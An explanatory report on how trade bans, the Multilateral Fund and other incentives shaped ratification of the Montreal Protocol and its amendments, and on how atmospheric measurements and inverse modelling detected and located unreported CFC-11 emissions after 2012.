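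Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that emitted 100 tonnes over its limit was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the 130 tonnes would be deducted from a future limit that the country itself had to accept, so it could bargain for a limit loose enough to cancel out the penalty.

The Montreal ban was closer to the steel case, because other countries would impose it and had their own reasons to do so. The import ban applied from 1990 and the ban on HCFCs later covered several states, so Barrett's claim that the Parties never actually had to impose the ban is too strong as a statement about the law. But it is fair to say that no major economy spent long under a full ban, which makes the theory hard to test. A threat may go unused because it works perfectly or because countries joined for other reasons and it never mattered.

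Barrett also argues that a treaty able to deter states from staying out can deter its members from cheating without harsher penalties. The worst thing a member can do is behave exactly like a non-member. If the others would punish that, they should also be willing to impose the smaller penalties needed for smaller breaches. As evidence, Barrett cites the Parties' implicit threat to restrict Russia's trade when Russia was heading for non-compliance in the 1990s. The argument assumes that the other members know about the breach. They knew about Russia's, but a penalty cannot deter the owners of a hidden factory if they expect nobody to find it.

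### When the mechanism fails

In the model, a ban can work only if the total trade a country stands to lose is worth more than what the country saves by free riding (9 versus 4 in the example). The ban works less well as these two values get closer.

Compliance may be too expensive for a trade ban to make joining worthwhile. If the net cost rises from 4 to 8, joining is worthwhile only when all nine other countries have already joined. At 10 it never is, because even the last country outside would lose 10 by joining and 9 by refusing. The ozone treaty had an advantage here. Barrett notes that CFC substitutes were fairly cheap compared with the harm from skin cancer, and that the companies making CFCs were in the best position to sell the substitutes. The OECD reports that DuPont, the main American producer, said in October 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within about five years,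 given the right incentives.

A country may also stay out because it trades enough with other non-members. Suppose two of the ten countries trade heavily with each other, so that this trade is worth 5 to each of them instead of 1. After the other eight have joined, either of the two would lose 9 by joining alone (4 in compliance costs and 5 in trade with its partner), but only 8 by staying out (its trade with the eight members). Both stay out, although each would lose only 4 if they joined together. The eight members have no reason to leave either, so the treaty can get stuck at eight.

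A large home market has a similar effect, because a country that makes and uses its own CFCs loses less from a trade ban. This is why India and China were so important. Together they had nearly 40 per cent of the world's population, and the OECD reports that both made joining conditional on adequate finance.

Customs officers also need to be able to identify the banned goods. Suppose the ban covers all trade between members and non-members, but officers can recognise only half of the goods. The trade at stake with each country then falls from 1 to 0.5, and joining is worthwhile only once all nine others have joined. If officers can recognise less than four ninths of the goods, joining is never worthwhile. The Parties avoided most of this difficulty when they dropped the proposal to cover goods made with CFCs but not containing them.

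The product list also increased the amount of trade at stake. American companies sold more than $500 million of CFCs in 1987, according to the OECD, while goods and services involving CFCs were worth $28 billion. These figures are for the whole American market rather than exports, but they indicate how much more trade a government could threaten by banning refrigerators as well as the gas inside them.

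The simple result can also fail when countries differ. Eichner and Pethig (2015) ran a numerical model of a climate agreement with two groups of countries that differed in their demand for fuel and in how much damage they suffered. Depending on the parameter values, an embargo on free riders could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases the threat of an embargo would have stabilized an otherwise unstable global agreement, but the members would not have wanted to carry out the threat. Payments among the members made it credible again in some of these cases.

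### Climate clubs and the uniform tariff

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed using trade in a similar way against climate change. A "climate club" of countries would adopt a common price on carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Barrett and Dannenberg describe his results as showing that the club could attract every country, only some or none, depending on the carbon price and the tariff.

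A uniform tariff spares customs officials from having to work out each product's greenhouse gas emissions, because they only have to know which country the goods came from. Almost every product involves some emissions, and two identical products from the same country can have very different emissions if their factories get electricity from different sources.

But a flat tariff is a cruder defence against leakage. Barrett distinguishes it from a border adjustment, which taxes imports according to the emissions released in making them and gives exporters a matching rebate. A border adjustment protects members' industries from competitors that pay no carbon price, but outsiders can still benefit from members' cuts without making their own. A flat tariff is meant to coerce outsiders into joining, and it applies the same rate to clothing as to steel. The Montreal ban could both press outsiders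 to join and limit leakage because it blocked the same goods whose production might have moved.

Members might still be willing to impose a tariff out of self-interest. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, a country gains a little by taxing another's goods as long as the other does not retaliate. Nordhaus assumed that all countries would agree beforehand not to retaliate against the club, but Barrett and Dannenberg reply that no government would have a reason to keep that promise.

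In the ten-country example, retaliation raises the number of members needed to make joining worthwhile. Suppose a tariff replaces the ban, costing the target country 1 and earning the country that imposes it 0.1. If outsiders do not retaliate, a country gains by joining once four of the other nine have joined. If they do, a member and an outsider each lose 0.9 from the tariffs between them, and joining is worthwhile only once seven of the other nine have joined.

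A complete ban leaves less room for retaliation in the same goods, because it has already stopped trade in both directions. A non-party could still have answered the Montreal ban with tariffs on unrelated goods. But the ban covered few products, and a government could escape it by complying, which was cheap in most cases, with help from the Fund for poor countries. A tariff on all of a country's exports would give it a much stronger reason to retaliate, and Barrett warns that using such broad restrictions to enforce a climate treaty that countries considered unfair could start a trade war.

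## What the record of ratification shows

If the trade ban drew states into the Protocol, more of them should have joined around the dates it took effect. States that relied on trade should also have joined sooner than states that could supply themselves. The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2010) lists the date each Party joined the Protocol and each of its first four amendments, which allows a rough test.

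### The count year by year

| Year | New Parties | Total at year end | Bans, money and deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 30 | 30 | |
| 1989 | 22 | 52 | Treaty in force from 1 January |
| 1990 | 13 | 65 | Import ban from 1 January; London meeting agrees the Fund in June |
| 1991 | 8 | 73 | First year of the Fund's budget |
| 1992 | 23 | 96 | Parties formally establish the Fund in December |
| 1993 | 34 | 130 | Export ban from 1 January; product ban by 27 May |
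| 1994 | 15 | 145 | |
| 1995 | 5 | 150 | |
| 1996 | 10 | 160 | CFC deadline for industrialised countries |
| 1997 | 2 | 162 | |
| 1998 | 5 | 167 | |
| 1999 | 4 | 171 | CFC freeze for Article 5 countries |
| 2000 | 3 | 174 | |
| 2001 | 9 | 183 | |
| 2002 | 1 | 184 | |
| 2003 | 2 | 186 | |
| 2004 | 2 | 188 | HCFC trade ban for industrialised countries |
| 2005 | 1 | 189 | |
| 2006 | 2 | 191 | |
| 2007 | 0 | 191 | |
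| 2008 | 2 | 193 | |
| 2009 | 3 | 196 | Universal ratification |

These totals cover only Parties that still existed in 2010, so counts made at the time can differ slightly.

The first 30 parties included the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and all twelve members of the European Community. They accounted for about 88 per cent of the 1986 consumption in the OECD's table of major users. From the day the treaty came into force, a non-party therefore faced a bloc with most of the world's market. In Barrett's terms, the group had probably already passed the tipping point for any country that depended heavily on trade in these goods.

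Even so, growth slowed in 1990 and 1991, and the largest surge came around the two later bans. Eleven states joined from February through September 1992, 35 in the next eight months, and 12 in the eight months after that. The export ban began midway through the second period and the product ban at its end. Dominica, Grenada, Jamaica, Lebanon and Peru all ratified on 31 March 1993, the deadline for non-parties to declare their compliance and get a provisional exemption. Brunei had belonged to the Vienna Convention, the Protocol's parent treaty, since 1990. It ratified the Protocol on 27 May 1993, the deadline for Parties to ban the listed products.

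The Fund could also explain the surge, since the Parties formally established it in December 1992 and most of the newcomers were developing countries. But an interim version already had a budget for 1991, and only 26 states joined in the 27 months between the London meeting and the end of September 1992. Some governments may have decided to join in 1990 and then needed two years to get parliamentary approval, but that would probably have spread the dates out more, so the bans better explain why they are bunched.

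Only one of the 35, El Salvador, ratified early enough to escape the export ban altogether. Membership starts 90 days after a state ratifies, so a government had to ratify by early October 1992 to be a Party on 1 January 1993. The others may have been slow, or they may have acted only once the loss of supplies was close or had already begun.

The states that joined late are weak evidence for or against the idea that the trade bans led countries to ratify. The OECD describes most of the 24 states still outside in 1997 as newly formed or affected by war. Somalia joined in 2001, Afghanistan in 2004 and Iraq in 2008. Timor-Leste was the last to join, on 16 September 2009.

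### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea is the OECD's main example of a country that joined because of the trade rules. It could probably have become self-sufficient in ozone-depleting chemicals, since its factories made 36 per cent of what the country consumed in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990. The first estimates of its compliance costs were also much higher than the help it could expect from the Fund. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe. It joined in February 1992.

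Most of those exports contained no CFCs, so only the proposed ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them would have covered them. The Parties dropped that proposal in 1993, more than a year after Korea had joined. If the OECD is right about Korea's motives, the possibility of a ban was enough to persuade it to join.

Joining also placed a fairly light burden on Korea at first. It entered as a developing country with the ten-year delay, and its consumption of CFCs and halons was 15 per cent higher in 1994 than in 1986. It lost its Article 5 status for a time because it consumed too much per person, then regained it in 1994 and accepted a request from the other Parties not to draw on the Fund. Money from the Fund is therefore a poor explanation for Korea's decision to join, although the government may have hoped for some in 1992.

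Taiwan offers a cleaner comparison because it could not join. It is not a member of the United Nations and does not appear in the Secretariat's list. It kept to the Protocol's limits even though it had no vote at the meetings and no claim on the Fund, which pays only Article 5 Parties. Taiwan was another large exporter, and the exemption from the trade bans for complying non-parties gave it a reason to follow the rules. Its behaviour fits a trade motive well, but concern for its reputation or the falling price of substitutes could have led to the same policy.

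Other governments later wrote ozone commitments into their trade agreements with Taiwan. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) lists agreements with Panama (2004), Guatemala (2006), El Salvador and Honduras (2008), Nicaragua (2008) and New Zealand (2013). All except New Zealand's made these commitments enforceable through the agreement's own dispute procedure. A trade agreement can thus bind a government that cannot ratify the environmental treaty, although all of these came long after industrialised countries had stopped using CFCs.

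### India and China

India and China stayed out of the Protocol while nearly all the big users of CFCs were in it, and neither the import ban nor the threat of further bans persuaded them to join. They told the other governments that they would join only if there was enough money. The Parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund at their London meeting in June 1990. China joined the Protocol in June 1991 and India in June 1992, and each accepted the London Amendment the same day. The Fund's first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and the Parties added $80 million to cover these two countries.

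India and China are the clearest evidence in the record that a trade ban was not enough by itself. Both had large home markets, so they had less to lose from a ban than Korea did. According to the OECD, the Fund brought them in, and the group was then large enough that nearly everyone else found it worthwhile to join.

That account overstates how many developing countries were waiting for money. By the Secretariat's dates, 58 of the eventual Parties had joined by the London meeting, and about half were developing countries, including Brazil, Malaysia, Thailand and Venezuela. The OECD, by contrast, writes that very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the meeting. Some of those that joined early may have expected help, but they did so before the other Parties had agreed to pay.

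China also felt pressure from its export markets. Its refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, while Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology sold more abroad. According to the OECD, this helped persuade China to bring its final deadline forward by five years, to 2005. The Parties' ban on importing CFC refrigerators did not start until 1993, so it cannot have caused the fall directly. Foreign buyers may have been preparing for the ban, but the OECD notes that consumers in the big markets had also begun to prefer CFC-free products.

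### Ratifying before the HCFC ban

The HCFC amendments offer a second test of whether countries rushed to ratify before a trade ban. The ban on HCFC trade with industrialised non-parties began on 1 January 2004. The United States had accepted the Copenhagen Amendment in 1994, and it ratified the Beijing Amendment on 1 October 2003. Because ratification took effect after 90 days, it became a party to the Beijing Amendment on 30 December, two days before the ban began.

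Many others missed the date. Austria and Italy ratified the Beijing Amendment in the autumn of 2004, and Australia, Ireland and Russia in 2005. The grace period for states that promised to ratify made the consequences of being late much milder. Between 2001 and 2009, the amendment gained from 11 to 23 ratifications a year, with no clear jump around the deadline.

The ban began to apply to Article 5 countries in 2013. In October 2010, 31 Parties had still not ratified the Beijing Amendment. Seven of them obtained exemptions in 2012 instead of ratifying in time.

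Kazakhstan comes closest to being a state that ratified because of the HCFC ban. It had accepted neither HCFC amendment by October 2010 and was one of four countries that the EPA listed in 2014 as still subject to the ban. All four ratified the Beijing Amendment by the end of 2014, soon after losing their legal trade in HCFCs with the Parties. This timing is consistent with the ban having pushed them to ratify, but the records don't include their reasons, and ratification was nearly universal by then anyway.

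### What the statistical studies found

Economists have looked for the same effects across many countries. They examined different questions, and none of their studies directly measures the effect of Article 4 on the original Protocol.

Countries may only have been doing what suited them. In *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, a working paper related to their 1997 article on voluntary cuts, Sandler and Murdoch examined how far countries reduced CFC emissions in the late 1980s. In the economic theory they used, a country that ignores other countries' interests still protects the ozone layer to some extent, and does more if it is richer or values the result more highly. In their regressions, national income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the variation in the cuts. They concluded that the cuts were "entirely consistent with non-cooperative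 behavior".

On this view, governments may have ratified a treaty that required little more than they had already chosen to do, and few would have needed the ban to persuade them. But the study covers early cuts, not decisions to join. A government may find it worthwhile to give up CFCs in spray cans and still want to free-ride when the treaty requires it to stop using them in refrigerators. At the London meeting in 1990, the Parties replaced the original target of a 50 per cent cut by 1998 with a complete phase-out.

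Countries had a reason to raise CFC production before the treaty, because a country with high past production could expect a more generous starting point for its cuts. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) tested for this with a model of two competing producers, the United States and the rest of the world. It found that strategic behaviour had raised world CFC production overall. Some of the later cuts may therefore have reversed increases that countries had made for bargaining purposes.

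The result that fits Barrett's theory least well comes from *Why Cooperate?*, in which Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) studied the decision to ratify. They used a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no choice, and allowed one country's choice to be related to another's. They rejected free riding as a motive for staying out, found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners, and concluded that most nations had acted without regard to what others did.

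A tipping model predicts the opposite, since each government's best choice depends on how many others have joined. But the United States, Japan and the European Community, the main markets for much of the world, had all ratified by the end of 1988. If nearly every country's largest trading partners had already joined, a comparison based on those partners can't show much about the pressure they exert. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against a chain of countries copying their neighbours than against a general fear of losing access to the big markets.

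*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) uses ratification dates to estimate how countries influenced each other's decisions to join the Montreal Protocol. In the model, the benefit of membership grows over time, and each government decides in every period whether to join yet. One country's membership can lead others to join sooner, as it would under a trade ban, or later, by giving them more to free-ride on. Wagner estimated which effect occurred and how strong it was, and ran simulations to explore what could produce it.

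Tipping is hard to identify from ratification dates because a shared deadline also produces a cluster. The 35 states that joined around the start of 1993 may have been reacting to each other's decisions, which would be tipping, or each may have been responding separately to the same deadline. The trade ban could be the cause in either case.

Lundberg and colleagues published the most detailed figures on ratification, covering the four amendments from 1990 to 1999. They left out the original Protocol because most states had joined it before any trade agreement contained an ozone provision. They used hazard models to estimate the chance that a country that had not yet ratified an amendment would do so in a given year. They had between 1,289 and 1,443 observations for each amendment, one for each country in each year. The table shows how much that chance rose with each additional trade agreement,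 and how much more it rose if the agreement had an ozone provision. The ends of each range come from two versions of the model.

| Amendment | Increase for each trade agreement | Further increase for each ozone provision |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal, 1997 | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing, 1999 | 8–48% | 16–77% |

The wide ranges show how much the estimates depend on the method. The effect of the ozone provisions was statistically significant only in the version that controlled for all fixed differences between countries, such as geography. Even that version cannot rule out that changes within a country explain the result. For example, a government that is opening its economy may sign trade agreements and ratify environmental treaties as part of the same policy change, without either causing the other. The results suggest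 that trade and ratification went together, but they are about trade agreements, and the Article 4 ban is only one possible reason for the link.

*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* finds a similar association in a much larger set of 647 environmental agreements. Those with provisions restricting economic activity tended to have more amendments. The proposed explanation is that such provisions lead businesses in non-party states to press their governments to join. But governments may also save trade provisions for the treaties they most intend to develop, which would produce the same pattern.

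### Other reasons to join

The OECD lists six other reasons Korea and other countries had for joining, and considers it impossible to separate their effects. Several are strong enough to explain a good part of the record of ratification without the trade ban.

The Fund is the best-supported explanation for why countries joined. India and China made financial help a condition of joining, and joined after the other Parties had met it. The Fund's budget then rose to $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999. Former communist countries that didn't qualify as Article 5 countries could get help from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. By 1997 it had approved nearly $120 million of ozone projects in 11 countries, and other countries had to join the Protocol before they could apply. For a poor country with few exports, such aid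 could easily matter more than a ban on selling refrigerators to the Parties.

But the Fund can't explain why industrialised countries joined, since they paid for it, or why Taiwan complied. It also doesn't account well for why ratifications bunched around the start of 1993. The Fund may even have encouraged some of the behaviour the treaty was meant to stop, as the OECD reports that countries rapidly acquired capacity to make ozone-depleting chemicals to claim more compensation.

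Cheap substitutes are a second explanation, which also applies to rich countries. By the late 1980s, the patents on CFCs had expired and the chemicals no longer earned DuPont large profits, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. DuPont also stood to profit from replacements, so governments considering ratification faced much less opposition from their chemical industries than they would have a decade earlier.

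A government needs little persuading to join a treaty when compliance costs almost nothing, and some CFC users even saved money by switching. Texas Instruments redesigned its production to reduce the need for cleaning circuit boards and cut its costs by more than $300,000 a year. Hydrocarbon propellants were saving American consumers an estimated $165 million a year on aerosols. In 1989 DuPont expected methods that used no fluorocarbons to replace 32 per cent of CFC use by 2000, and four years later it had raised that forecast to 49 per cent.

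Few people knew that substitutes would be cheap when the early members signed, so low costs explain the ratifications of 1993 better than those of 1988. The low costs were also partly a result of the treaty. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* shows that the Protocol increased both scientific research and innovation on alternatives to ozone-depleting chemicals. The trade rules may have contributed by convincing companies that no large market for CFCs would survive.

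For developing countries, the late deadlines may have mattered as much as the price. A country that joined in 1992 under Article 5 had no CFC limit to meet until 1999 and could keep using the chemicals until 2010. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons rose by 55 per cent in Thailand, 69 per cent in Indonesia, 109 per cent in the Philippines and 193 per cent in India, all of which were Parties by 1992. A minister could ratify at once and leave most of the cost to a successor. Still, 46 of the 60 developing countries with approved national programmes in 1995 had committed to phasing out the chemicals before 2010.

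However, a low cost is not a reason to join, because staying out would have been cheaper still if non-members had kept their trade and received as much money as members. Late deadlines and cheap substitutes reduce what a country saves by free riding, so in Barrett's model a smaller threat or payment is enough to bring it in. This makes it more plausible that the trade ban worked, even though the ban had a smaller incentive to overcome.

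The last rival explanation is that for some of the founders, including the United States, action against ozone depletion was worthwhile even if they acted alone (Sunstein 2019). American companies used about a third of the world's CFCs in 1987, so the country's own cuts made a noticeable difference to the ozone layer. The health benefits of controlling the chemicals were also very large. By one estimate, which the OECD reproduces, the limits agreed by 1992 would prevent about 6,500 skin cancer cases per million Americans in 2100, compared with having no limits. The United States had already banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway had taken similar steps.

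American self-interest explains very well why the United States ratified in April 1988 without anyone threatening its trade. It doesn't explain why Gambia or Peru ratified, since their own emissions were too small to affect anybody's risk of skin cancer. But leakage gives a country that acts early a motive to ban trade with those that stay out. American self-interest could therefore account for the first members and, through the ban they adopted, for some of the later ones.

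### The Kigali Amendment as a partial test

The Kigali Amendment separates the ban from the other incentives better than any earlier episode. Its limits on HFCs began in 2019 for industrialised countries and in 2024 for most developing ones, but its ban on trade with non-parties doesn't start until 2033. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), 175 of the 198 Parties, with more than 92 per cent of the world's population, had ratified it by October 2026. All of them ratified more than six years before they could have lost any trade under the ban.

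By October 2010, nearly 11 years after the Parties adopted the Beijing Amendment, 84 per cent of them had ratified it. Its trade ban had applied to industrialised states for almost seven years and was little more than two years away for the rest. Kigali, whose trade ban was further off, reached 88 per cent in ten years. If a nearby ban were the main reason for ratifying, Kigali should have fallen behind.

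Money probably did more to encourage countries to ratify the Kigali Amendment. By October 2026 the Multilateral Fund had approved HFC plans worth $174.5 million in 91 countries. Joining was also easier than it had been around 1990, because every government already belonged to the Protocol and had experience of reporting and licensing under it. For these reasons, the Kigali record can't show that the original Protocol would have gained nearly all its members without a trade ban.

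The ban on HFC trade with non-parties may already have influenced ratification, because governments have known since 2016 that it would start in 2033. A company deciding whether to build an HFC factory has to consider whether it will still have export customers then, and may press its government to ratify long before that date. Similarly, governments knew in 1987 that trade restrictions were coming, so the 30 states that joined the Montreal Protocol in 1988 may have done so to avoid a ban that had not yet started.

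If any early ratification can count as anticipation of a trade ban and any late one as a reaction to it, no set of dates could disprove the theory that bans prompt countries to ratify. The Kigali Amendment is a better test because a government that ratified in 2019 did so 14 years before the ban takes effect, and few governments plan that far ahead for the sake of trade in refrigerants. The 23 Parties that have not ratified it will soon provide a better test still. If the ban has an effect of its own, those that trade heavily in HFCs should ratify in the last two or three years before 2033, and sooner than those that hardly trade in them.

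## How air measurements revealed and located the new emissions

Ratification records show which states accepted the CFC limits, but not whether factories obeyed them. The CFC-11 production that governments reported fell from 32 Gg in 2002 to less than 0.5 Gg a year from 2010, so the ban appeared to be working almost perfectly. Scientists could check these reports against measurements of the air, because most of the CFC-11 used in foam eventually escapes into the atmosphere.

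### Calculating emissions from concentrations

Nature produces practically no CFC-11, and the gas leaves the atmosphere almost entirely by breaking up under ultraviolet light in the stratosphere. Each year the amount in the air therefore rises by whatever people emit and falls by whatever sunlight destroys. The amount destroyed is roughly the total divided by the gas's lifetime, so

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)

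Scientists measure CFC-11 in parts per trillion (ppt), the number of its molecules in every trillion molecules of air. A concentration of 1 ppt near the ground corresponds to about 23 Gg of CFC-11 in the whole atmosphere. The table shows the formula's results for two periods, using a CFC-11 lifetime of 57.5 years.

| | 2002–2012 | Around 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 245 ppt | 232 ppt |
| Yearly change in concentration | −2.1 ppt | −1.0 ppt |
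| Amount in the air | 5,635 Gg | 5,336 Gg |
| Amount destroyed each year | 98 Gg | 93 Gg |
| Yearly change in the amount | −48 Gg | −23 Gg |
| Emissions each year | 50 Gg | 70 Gg |

The concentration fell in both periods because sunlight destroyed more CFC-11 than people released. The only sign of higher emissions was the slower fall in the later period.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues published the first evidence of the new emissions in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). They estimated that global CFC-11 emissions averaged 54 ± 3 Gg a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67 ± 3 Gg a year from 2014 to 2016, a rise of 13 ± 5 Gg a year.

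The simple formula gives slightly different results because it treats the atmosphere as one well-mixed box. CFC-11 enters near the ground and breaks up far above it, and air takes years to circulate through the stratosphere. During the steady decline of 2002 to 2012, the stratosphere still contained older air with more CFC-11 in it. Sunlight therefore destroyed more than the ground-level concentration implies, and emissions must have been above 50 Gg. When the decline slowed near the ground, the amount in the stratosphere was still falling at roughly the old rate. The total was therefore dropping by more than 23 Gg a year, so 70 Gg is too high. The dates don't quite match either, since the rate of 1.0 ppt comes from mid-2015 to mid-2017. A difference of 0.1 ppt in the yearly rate changes the result by 2.3 Gg.

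Montzka and colleagues modeled the atmosphere as three boxes, one for the stratosphere and one for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere. In their model, the hemispheres exchange air over about 1.1 years, and the stratosphere and lower atmosphere do so over about two years. A 12-box model gave very similar results.

CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime is a large source of uncertainty. The best estimate is 52 years, with a likely range of 43 to 67, and Montzka and colleagues chose 57.5 to match one of their detailed atmospheric models. Using 52 in the simple formula raises the two results to about 60 and 80 Gg, but the difference between them is still about 20 Gg. An error in the lifetime therefore distorts the estimated total much more than the estimated rise, which was the evidence of a breach.

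### What changed after 2012

The measurements came from 12 remote NOAA sites between northern Canada and the South Pole. About once a week, when the wind brings clean air, staff at each site fill a pair of flasks and send them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. In recent years, the two flasks have typically agreed to within 0.25 ppt. Six of the sites also have instruments that test the air several times a day. The uncertainty in the yearly global average is 0.1 to 0.2 ppt, equivalent to 1.5 to 3 Gg of emissions, so a rise of 13 Gg is clearly detectable.

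Small calibration differences can substantially change emissions estimates. From 2008 to 2012, some NOAA instruments showed CFC-11 falling about 0.2 ppt a year faster than the other main global network did, a difference equivalent to nearly 5 Gg of emissions a year. The difference became negligible after NOAA revised its calibration scale in 2016, and all three of the agency's measurement systems recorded the later slowdown in CFC-11's decline.

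Scientists had expected the CFC-11 concentration to fall faster each year as less of the gas remained in old foam. Instead, it fell by a steady 2.1 ppt a year for the decade after 2002, which already suggested that scientists were missing something about the gas. After 2012 the decline slowed to about half that rate. NOAA's fact sheet *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) gives an expected decline of 2.5 ppt a year for 2015 to 2017 and a measured decline of 1.1 ppt a year.

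| Year | Estimated emissions (Gg) | Reported production (Gg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 82 | 54 |
| 2002 | 54 | 32 |
| 2006 | 51 | 11 |
| 2010 | 51 | 0.4 |
| 2012 | 51 | 0.3 |
| 2013 | 59 | 0.0 |
| 2014 | 69 | 0.1 |
| 2015 | 65 | – |
| 2016 | 68 | – |

Emissions had last been this high around 2000, when governments were still reporting 44 Gg of production a year.

The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres was separate evidence of new emissions. Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere and takes about a year to mix across the equator, so northern air always contains slightly more of it. That gap should shrink as emissions fall, but after 2012 it widened by 50 per cent. Slower mixing between the hemispheres could have had the same effect only if the exchange time had lengthened from 1.1 to 1.7 years, which would also have widened the gaps for other industrial gases.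 Measurements of two of these, the refrigerants HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, indicated that mixing had changed by less than 10 per cent.

The first clue to the location came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. In autumn, winds sometimes carry polluted air there from eastern Asia, where industry emits large amounts of HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, a solvent. From 2009, the concentrations of these two gases rose and fell together every autumn. CFC-11 followed this pattern only after 2012.

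Montzka and colleagues used a wind model to trace where the air in individual samples had been. Air that had passed over eastern Asia contained extra HCFC-22 in both 2011 and 2016, but extra CFC-11 only in 2016. The air had taken similar routes in both years, so a change in the wind is unlikely to explain the difference.

The team also used the ratios between the gases to estimate China's emissions at 30 to 40 Gg a year for 2014 to 2017, 10 to 35 Gg more than in 2008 and 2009. An increase of 35 Gg would be nearly three times the global rise, so the method was too crude to determine how much came from China. The team attributed the new emissions only to eastern Asia and said that its data could not firmly identify their origin.

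### Whether the winds could explain it

Changes high in the atmosphere could slow the decline in CFC-11 near the ground without any new emissions. Air sinking from the stratosphere has lost some of its CFC-11, so it dilutes the CFC-11 in the air below. If less of this air sinks, the concentration at ground level falls more slowly. The circulation was unusual in some of these years, which included a strong El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific) in late 2015 and early 2016.

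To test this, Montzka and colleagues ran two three-dimensional models of the atmosphere with reconstructions of the actual winds. CFC-11 fell faster in the models than in reality when they kept emissions at the 2012 level, and too slowly when they added the full rise in emissions. They concluded that changes in circulation could account for up to half of the estimated rise, so the true increase might have been only about 6.5 Gg a year. Most of the mismatch disappeared when they repeated the winds of 2012 in every later year, which supports the view that the winds had caused it.

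But the winds could not account for the whole rise. The gap between the hemispheres did not widen in any simulation with constant emissions. A change in circulation should also have affected other long-lived gases, but neither CFC-12 nor CFC-113 showed a change as large or as lasting.

### Why faster leaks from old foam were unlikely

If old foam had started to release its gas faster, emissions could have risen without anyone breaking the treaty. Montzka and colleagues calculated how much faster the release would have had to be. The Parties' Technology and Economic Assessment Panel had estimated that the bank, the CFC-11 still held in foam and other products, contained 1,420 Gg in 2008. Emissions from 2008 to 2015 totaled about 460 Gg, so about 960 Gg would have been left in 2016 if nobody was making significant amounts of new CFC-11.

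In 2008, emissions of 55 Gg were 3.9 per cent of the bank. If the bank had also been the source of all 68 Gg emitted in 2016, it would have released 7.1 per cent of what remained. NOAA similarly calculates that the release rate would have had to double in ten years, from 3.5 to 7 per cent. If the rate had stayed at 3.9 per cent, emissions would have fallen to about 40 Gg by 2016. By this calculation, about 28 Gg was unexplained that year. This is twice the published rise because it accounts for the expected decline in emissions from old foam.

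No known process would make foam leak twice as fast. Experts expected the demolition of old buildings to raise emissions only slightly and gradually, starting in rich countries, which had used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s. But US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Stockpiles outside foam were too small to supply a large new use. Factories making HCFC-22 can produce some CFC-11 by accident, but the amounts should be small, and most manufacturers would capture them.

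This argument depends on the size of the bank, which the experts could only estimate from past production and assumed leak rates. A larger bank could produce the same emissions with a lower release rate. For example, if it had contained 2,000 Gg in 2008, the rate would have had to rise only from 2.8 per cent that year to 4.4 per cent in 2016. But most of that increase would still have had to happen in two years, from 2.9 per cent in 2012 to 4.1 per cent in 2014. New production explains this timing much better than a faster release from the bank, which would also have had to coincide with the arrival of CFC-11 in polluted air from eastern Asia.

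The steady emissions from 2002 to 2012 are also hard to reconcile with a shrinking bank. Some foam may have been leaking faster than expected, or someone may have been making unreported CFC-11 before 2012. The evidence of new production is much stronger for the rise after 2012, because that rise was sudden.

### How inverse modelling locates a source

Remote stations are good for measuring global totals because the air that reaches them is well mixed, but the mixing removes most of the information about where a gas came from. To locate a source, scientists need a station close enough to record separate plumes. They then use inverse modelling, working back from the measured concentrations to the emissions that would have produced them.

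For each air sample, a computer model releases thousands of imaginary particles at the station and follows them backwards through the recorded winds for days or weeks. If many particles pass close to the ground in some area, emissions there would have had a strong effect on the sample. The sample's footprint is a map of these effects, showing how many ppt each gigagram of yearly emissions in a given place would add at the station.

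Suppose that two regions, A and B, emit CFC-11. On Monday, each gigagram a year from A adds 0.8 ppt at the station and each gigagram from B adds 0.2 ppt. The station records 9 ppt more than clean background air contains. By Thursday the wind has shifted, so that A adds 0.1 ppt per gigagram and B adds 0.6, and the station records an extra 4 ppt. The emissions must satisfy both equations:

0.8A + 0.2B = 9

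0.1A + 0.6B = 4

The only solution is 10 Gg a year from A and 5 Gg from B. If the wind had always crossed the two regions in the same proportions, nobody could have separated their emissions.

A real inversion may cover hundreds or thousands of areas, and its model of the winds is never perfect. Many different emission maps will then fit the measurements about equally well. Most methods deal with this by starting from a *prior*, a first guess at the emissions with a margin of error. Hu, Montzka and colleagues (2022), in *Continental-scale contributions to the global CFC-11 emission increase between 2012 and 2017*, looked for the set of emissions *s* that gives the smallest value of

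½(z − Hs)ᵀR⁻¹(z − Hs) + ½(s − p)ᵀQ⁻¹(s − p)

Here *z* is the list of measured enhancements above background, *H* contains the footprints and *p* is the prior. *R* describes the expected errors in matching the measurements, and *Q* describes the expected errors in the prior. The left-hand term grows when the emissions fit the measurements badly, and the right-hand term grows when they depart from the prior.

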